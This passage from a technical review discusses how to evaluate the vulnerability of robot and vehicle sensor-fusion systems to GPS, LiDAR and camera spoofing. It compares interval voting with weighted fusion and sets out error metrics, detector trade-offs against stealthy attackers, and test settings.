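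The worst-case step takes little compute. On a small onboard computer, it took 0.05 ms for each radio reading and 2.92 ms for each GPS reading. The adapter took 21 to 30 ms but ran only once a second.

The absorbed bias described earlier also occurs naturally in the GPS recordings. About 94% of the original filter's squared error came from biases that lasted through a 30-second window. The normalised innovation squared should have averaged 3 but was typically 0.13, so the readings agreed with the filter's predictions much more closely than expected. Yet the squared position error was 22.7 on a scale where 3 would have matched the filter's covariance. A filter that adjusts its weights by the innovation would therefore have suppressed almost nothing.

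Two older methods that estimate the measurement noise covariance R from the innovations raised the position error by 38.6% and 24.0%. Because the innovations were small, both methods cut the receiver's assumed standard deviation to about a tenth, as if the receiver were accurate. An injected bias that the filter had absorbed could have the same effect.

Jang and colleagues state that the worst-case step cannot correct a wrong mean and does not make the gate robust. The step covers only distributions with the predicted mean, so it does not directly protect against a constant injected bias. In the drone flights, its added benefit came from redistributing the motion model's uncertainty between directions. More uncertainty in the prediction gives the sensors more weight, including any sensor with false readings.

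### Voting instead of averaging

Interval-based fusion combines sensor readings by how they overlap, without using weights. Each sensor supplies a range that should contain the true position. The computer scientist Keith Marzullo published the standard rule for combining these ranges in 1990. If at most f of n sensors can be wrong, the fused range runs from the lowest to the highest position that lies inside at least n − f of the ranges.

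If the running example also includes a camera with a variance of 4 m², and each sensor's range extends three standard deviations either side of its reading, the ranges are ±6 m for GPS and the camera and ±3 m for LiDAR. To tolerate one false sensor, the rule uses positions inside at least two of the three ranges. The two accurate ranges both contain the true position, so the fused range does too.

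The fused range can't be wider than 12 m either. Its lowest and highest points each lie inside two of the three sensor ranges, so at least one sensor range contains both, and no sensor range is wider than 12 m. The midpoint is therefore never more than 6 m from the true value, whatever the false sensor reports and however long the attack lasts.

In practice the error is often smaller. If the two accurate sensors read exactly the right position, a false GPS reading can move the midpoint by at most 1.5 m, and a false LiDAR reading cannot move it at all. With weighted averaging, a 10 m bias on GPS would move the fused position by 1.7 m, and the same bias on LiDAR would move it by 6.7 m. Voting gives LiDAR no extra influence for being precise, so an adversary gains nothing by corrupting the most precise sensor.

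The drawback is that the robot makes poor use of its best sensor when there is no attack. About two thirds of the time, the LiDAR reading is within 3 m of both the others, and the midpoint is then just the average of the GPS and camera readings. The midpoint's overall mean squared error is about 1.5 m², compared with 0.67 m² for weighted fusion of the three sensors and 1 m² for LiDAR alone. The fused range can be up to 12 m wide, whereas three standard deviations either side of the weighted estimate span about 5 m.

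The guarantee also depends on each accurate sensor's range containing the true value. Gaussian noise has no limit, so a range of three standard deviations either side of the reading misses the true value about once in 370 readings. Wider ranges miss less often but allow larger errors from a false sensor.

To tolerate one false sensor, a filter with only GPS and LiDAR must accept any position in the range given by either sensor, so a false reading can stretch the fused range without limit. Adding a third sensor doesn't help if two sensors share the same false position, because they outvote the accurate one.

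## How should the vulnerability of a fusion system be measured?

The tests described so far are hard to compare. Some researchers reported the average error, while others reported the largest deviation or a success rate, and their settings ranged from noise-free simulations to outdoor flights. A filter can do well on one measure and badly on another, so the choice of measure can determine whether a system looks vulnerable.

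### Average error, largest error and task limits

The standard measure of accuracy is the root mean squared error (RMSE):

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\|x_k-\hat x_k\|^2}$$

where x is the true state and x̂ is the estimate. Squaring gives large errors more weight, but a short failure can still disappear in a long drive. Suppose a car's sideways error is 0.05 m for 95 seconds and 2 m for five seconds. The RMSE is 0.45 m, half the 0.895 m that takes a car off a local road, although the car spent five seconds beyond that limit.

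The largest deviation would reveal this failure, but it depends on a single moment, so it does not distinguish a brief spike from a lasting error. It also tends to grow with the length of the test and the number of runs, which makes it a poor way to compare tests of different lengths.

Both measures need a sensible standard of comparison. *Spoofing-Resilient LiDAR-GPS Factor Graph Localization with Chimera Authentication* reports mean and maximum errors for several rates of false GPS drift. The resilient system's error stayed well below that of LiDAR odometry alone. But LiDAR odometry drifted by a hundred metres or more in 200 seconds, so a system could have a much smaller error and still be far outside its lane.

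A task limit is the largest deviation the robot can tolerate. For highways, Shen and colleagues set the limit for leaving the road at 1.945 m, more than twice the local-road limit. An error of 1.5 m therefore counts as a failure on a local road but not on a highway. A pass or fail result doesn't show the margin, since errors of 0.05 m and 0.88 m both pass. A sideways limit also ignores errors along the road, which could make a car stop in the middle of a junction.

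### Success rates and times

A success rate is the share of trials in which an injection pushes the robot past its limit. It depends heavily on how long the attack may last, so a percentage means little without the duration. FusionRipper's average success rate was above 75% when the attack could last 30 seconds, and 98.6% for the off-road goal when it could last two minutes.

Time to failure can also mislead, because researchers usually average it over successful attacks only. On the Apollo recording, successful FusionRipper attacks took 29 seconds on average. A version without the waiting stage took eight seconds, which makes it look more dangerous, but it succeeded only about a tenth as often. Plotting the share of all trials in which the fusion system has failed by each moment avoids this problem. Designers can then compare the curve with the time their robot needs to detect the attack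 and stop.

*ARMOR* (2025), a paper on training drone controllers to withstand sensor attacks, reports success rate, crash rate and average drift. Under GPS attacks, its controller succeeded in 87% of trials and never crashed, so the crash rate leaves out the 13% of trials that failed. A rival controller had the same average drift, 0.1 m, but succeeded in only 82% of trials.

### Actual error and reported error

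A robot can slow down if its filter reports that its position is uncertain by 5 m. The greater danger is a large error with a small reported uncertainty. *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015) points out that RMSE cannot reveal this, because it ignores the covariance P. The normalised estimation error squared (NEES) includes it:

$$\mathrm{NEES} = (x-\hat x)^\top P^{-1}(x-\hat x)$$

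If the filter's model is right, the normalized estimation error squared (NEES) has an average equal to the number of components in the state, or 1 for a single position. A higher average means the filter is overconfident. Calculating the NEES requires the true state, so it works only in simulation or with an external reference, as *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes.

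The normalised innovation squared can be computed without knowing the true state, but it cannot replace the normalised estimation error squared (NEES) during an attack. A 10 m bias shared by GPS and LiDAR has no lasting effect on the innovations, but in the running example it raises the average NEES from 1 to about 320.

One run is too little evidence, and *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) recommends averaging the NEES at each moment over many simulated runs. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) describes a test for this average. For N runs and L state components, N times the average follows a chi-squared distribution with NL degrees of freedom. For a single position and 20 runs, a consistent filter's average should be between 0.48 and 1.71 in 95% of tests. With 100 runs, the range narrows to 0.74–1.30.

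The NEES also has limitations. A filter that is 10 m wrong and reports a standard deviation of 10 m gets the ideal score of 1. *Matrix-Valued Measures and Wishart Statistics for Target Tracking Applications* (2024) notes that the measure penalises overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. A reported variance that is four times too small gives an average of 4, which is 3 above the ideal, while one that is four times too large gives 0.25, only 0.75 below it.

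Averaging over time can hide an attack as well. If the NEES is 0.5 for nine tenths of a drive and 5.5 for the remaining tenth, the overall average is 1. Plotting the NEES against time, next to the error in metres, is better.

### Detection rates and attackers who adapt

A detection rate is the share of attacks that trigger an alarm, so it depends on which attacks the researchers choose. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, demonstrated this on a room-sized water treatment plant. They first falsified an acidity sensor's readings, interfered with a pump and tried several random attacks. A detector that accumulated evidence over time had a detection rate of 100% on these attacks.

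They then assumed an attacker who knew the detector's model, test and threshold and kept the test statistic just below the threshold. Against a more detailed linear model than in the first test, this attacker could make the water acidic enough to damage the plant's filters in under three minutes.

The detection rate for such an attacker is zero by definition, whichever detector the plant uses, so it cannot show which detector is better. Urbina and colleagues instead plot two quantities for each threshold:

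- The vertical axis is the greatest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time.
- The horizontal axis is the expected time between false alarms.

A stricter detection threshold reduces the possible deviation but causes more false alarms. If the possible deviation is plotted against the number of false alarms, the better detector has the lower curve, because it allows less deviation for the same number of false alarms.

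The time between false alarms is easier to interpret than a false alarm rate, because interpreting the rate requires knowing how often the detector makes a decision. A rate of 0.1% means a false alarm every 100 seconds at ten decisions a second, but only about every 17 hours at one decision a minute.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking, as two invented detectors show. Both monitor the running example's filter with GPS alone, at ten readings a second. Detector A tests each innovation separately, and detector B uses CUSUM, set to detect an offset of 0.5 m. The filter uses every reading, even after an alarm.

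With one false alarm every 100 seconds, both detectors catch almost every sudden 10 m error. Detector A usually raises an alarm at the first false reading, while B needs about five, so a test with this fixed attack would favour A. The table shows how far an attacker who knows the detector and sees every innovation could move the estimate in ten seconds without an alarm. The figures for B cover one of its two sums and use a standard approximation.

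| Average time between false alarms | Detector A (invented) | Detector B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 115 m | 8 m |
| 100 s | 147 m | 11 m |
| 17 min | 174 m | 16 m |

Detector A is far worse than B because the attacker can push every innovation to the limit. Against B, the attacker can use up the threshold only once, which moves the estimate by about 6 m in the middle row. After that, B's allowance limits the drift to 0.5 m/s. Even B would not keep a car in its lane, and ranking the two detectors would not show this.

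Urbina and colleagues found the same advantage for accumulated evidence in all their settings, with exceptions only at very low thresholds. In one experiment, an attacker tried to overflow a water tank. A cumulative test prevented the overflow with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms, while a test on single readings prevented it only at thresholds that caused many false alarms. The 170-minute average is based on about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation, so the true average could be anywhere from about one hour to 13 hours.

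The metric measures a worst case, since few real attackers know the detector this well. It also depends on what "undetected" means. Urbina and colleagues count an attack as undetected only if it triggers no alarms. The hidden attacks that Hashemi and colleagues describe trigger alarms at the normal rate and may cause more harm.

*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) uses the same trade-off to design a defence. It suggests randomly changing the time between false alarms from one period to the next, so that the attacker cannot adjust to a fixed threshold.

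### Simulations, recordings and real robots

The test setting affects the result as much as the measure does. The table compares five common settings.

| Setting | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Researchers know the true state and can change one factor at a time | The noise is only what the researchers put in |
| Recorded traces | Real sensor noise and realistic false alarms | The robot cannot respond to the false estimate |
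| Closed-loop simulation | Follows an error through to a collision | Simplified noise and physics |
| Emulated injection in real flight | Real motion, wind and timing | Assumes that interference would produce the chosen error |
| Physical interference | Tests the complete attack | Costly, sometimes dangerous or illegal, and usually few trials |

Synthetic data can make a system look too safe. In Shen and colleagues' noise-free drive, the worst deviation was 0.076 m, but 90.3% of the windows from the real drive exceeded that. The measured vulnerability also depends on the variances researchers choose. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) simulates simultaneous attacks on a drone's satellite positioning and LiDAR, with standard deviations of 0.6 m and 0.9 m. With those values, inverse-variance weighting would give satellite positioning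 69% of the weight, compared with 20% in the running example, so the same false satellite position would shift the fused estimate more than three times as far.

Recorded traces contain real noise, but they don't show how control affects later measurements. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) explains that a drone's navigation software acts on the estimated state, not the true one. On a real road, a car steers to correct a deviation that exists only in its estimate, and its LiDAR and IMU then measure the new path. In a recording, the car stays in its lane regardless of the estimate, and the unaffected sensors' data still reflect the original path.

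The difference may be small for a GPS attack on a car. If a linear filter accounts correctly for the steering, the car's motion cancels out of the error between the estimated and true positions. This fits Shen and colleagues' finding that adding the steering response to the recording barely changed the success rate. However, they adjusted the position calculated from LiDAR, not the raw scans, so the test could not show whether the scans would still match the map once the car had left its lane.

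Testing a gyroscope attack on recorded data can be misleading because the recording doesn't include the controller's response to the attack. Adding 1° per second to the recorded readings makes the gyroscope indicate a rotation while the other sensors show a level drone. In Han and Kim's attack, the controller responded to the false readings, so the drone turned while its gyroscope indicated no rotation.

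The controller can also determine how much lasting harm an attack does. In a simulated power grid, Urbina and colleagues found that a controller that responded to accumulated error eventually cancelled the effect of false commands, while a simpler controller did not. False sensor readings had the same long-term effect with both controllers.

No single test setting is enough to measure a fusion system's vulnerability. Urbina and colleagues rate real data as best for measuring false alarms and worst for measuring harm. They rate simulation the opposite way and place physical testbeds in between. An evaluation could therefore use recordings to set the alarm threshold, use closed-loop simulation to find the greatest deviation at that threshold, and then check a few of the worst cases on a real robot.

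### How often researchers test attacks against fusion

Many studies leave out fusion. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on attacks and defences in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* and found that researchers had evaluated only 4 of 59 object-detection or localisation attacks under sensor fusion. Success against one sensor is weak evidence of harm to the whole vehicle, because another sensor may correct the error.

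The same gap weakens claims that fusion is a good defence. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* reports that 16 of 48 studies propose multi-sensor defences, often without evidence that the fusion method could handle the attack in question.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues also stress that many attacks must last several camera frames or LiDAR scans, since filters and trackers can correct brief errors. If an attack succeeds in 90% of frames and its success in each frame is independent, it succeeds in ten consecutive frames only 35% of the time. A tracker can also help the attacker by continuing to track a false object through frames where the attack fails. The success rate per frame therefore doesn't show whether the vehicle would brake or crash.

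*Discovering Sensor-Fusion-Vulnerabilities in autonomous driving systems against LiDAR attacks* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source platform for testing this final outcome. The platform connects Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, to the AWSIM simulator. The researchers removed a parked car from the simulated LiDAR data, using per-frame success rates from earlier physical experiments on moving vehicles.

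The simulated vehicle hit the parked car in all five runs with LiDAR alone and in all five with each of two camera-LiDAR configurations. The camera did not help because Autoware used its detections only to confirm objects that LiDAR had already found, and the LiDAR points had disappeared.

This explanation is more convincing than the numbers. Five collisions in five runs are compatible with a true collision rate as low as about 48%, and the poster doesn't report a rate without the attack. The attack was also so effective that the test could not have revealed a small benefit from fusion. A weaker attack might have shown a difference between the three configurations.

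*Robustness Analysis of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion Algorithms Under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared five algorithms under attacks of varying strength, including blurring of the camera image. In the preliminary results, performance consistently fell as the attacks grew stronger. Such a test would be most useful to a designer if it identified the strength at which each algorithm can no longer detect objects in time.

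### A minimum evaluation

A useful evaluation of a fusion system needs at least six things:

1. An unattacked baseline on the same routes. Without it, ordinary errors can look like successful attacks. The baseline also shows how much accuracy a defence costs when nobody is interfering.

2. Injections into each sensor alone and into several sensors together. In the running example, a test of GPS alone would miss the larger errors that a LiDAR bias or a shared bias causes.

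3. Several shapes of noise, including white noise, a constant bias, a ramp and missing data. ARMOR's tests also include a bias that grows in steps. The ranking of two systems can change with the type of error. Yang, Pham and Yang (2024), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of LiDAR Odometry and Localization*, applied 18 kinds of corruption to LiDAR data. The position error of odometry rose from 0.5% to more than 80%, while localisation against a map remained accurate.

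4. Periods when the filter has low confidence. An average over a whole drive can hide the few moments when take-over is possible, so researchers should start attacks throughout the drive and report the results by the size of P. The choice of route matters too. Among the 18 local Korean recordings that Shen and colleagues considered, the filter's average covariance ranged from 0.0032 to 33.4.

5. An attacker who knows the detector. This gives an estimate of the worst undetected error, which fixed attacks cannot provide. Researchers should adapt the attack to each threshold and defence. A weaker attacker is also worth testing, since a system that fails only against perfect knowledge is safer than one that fails against random errors.

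6. False alarms measured on real data. Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks*, warn that the actual false alarm rate can be much higher than a Gaussian model predicts. If only the mean and variance are right, a threshold designed for 5% could produce false alarms up to 26% of the time. Guaranteeing 5% would require raising the threshold from 3.841 to 20, which in the running example widens the limit on GPS innovations from 4.4 m to 10 m. Flight logs such as those in *UAV-SEAD* (2026), which come from warehouses, sports halls, hangars and outdoor sites, let researchers measure the rate directly. They should also test what the robot does after a false alarm, because an unnecessary emergency landing can cause a crash without any attack.
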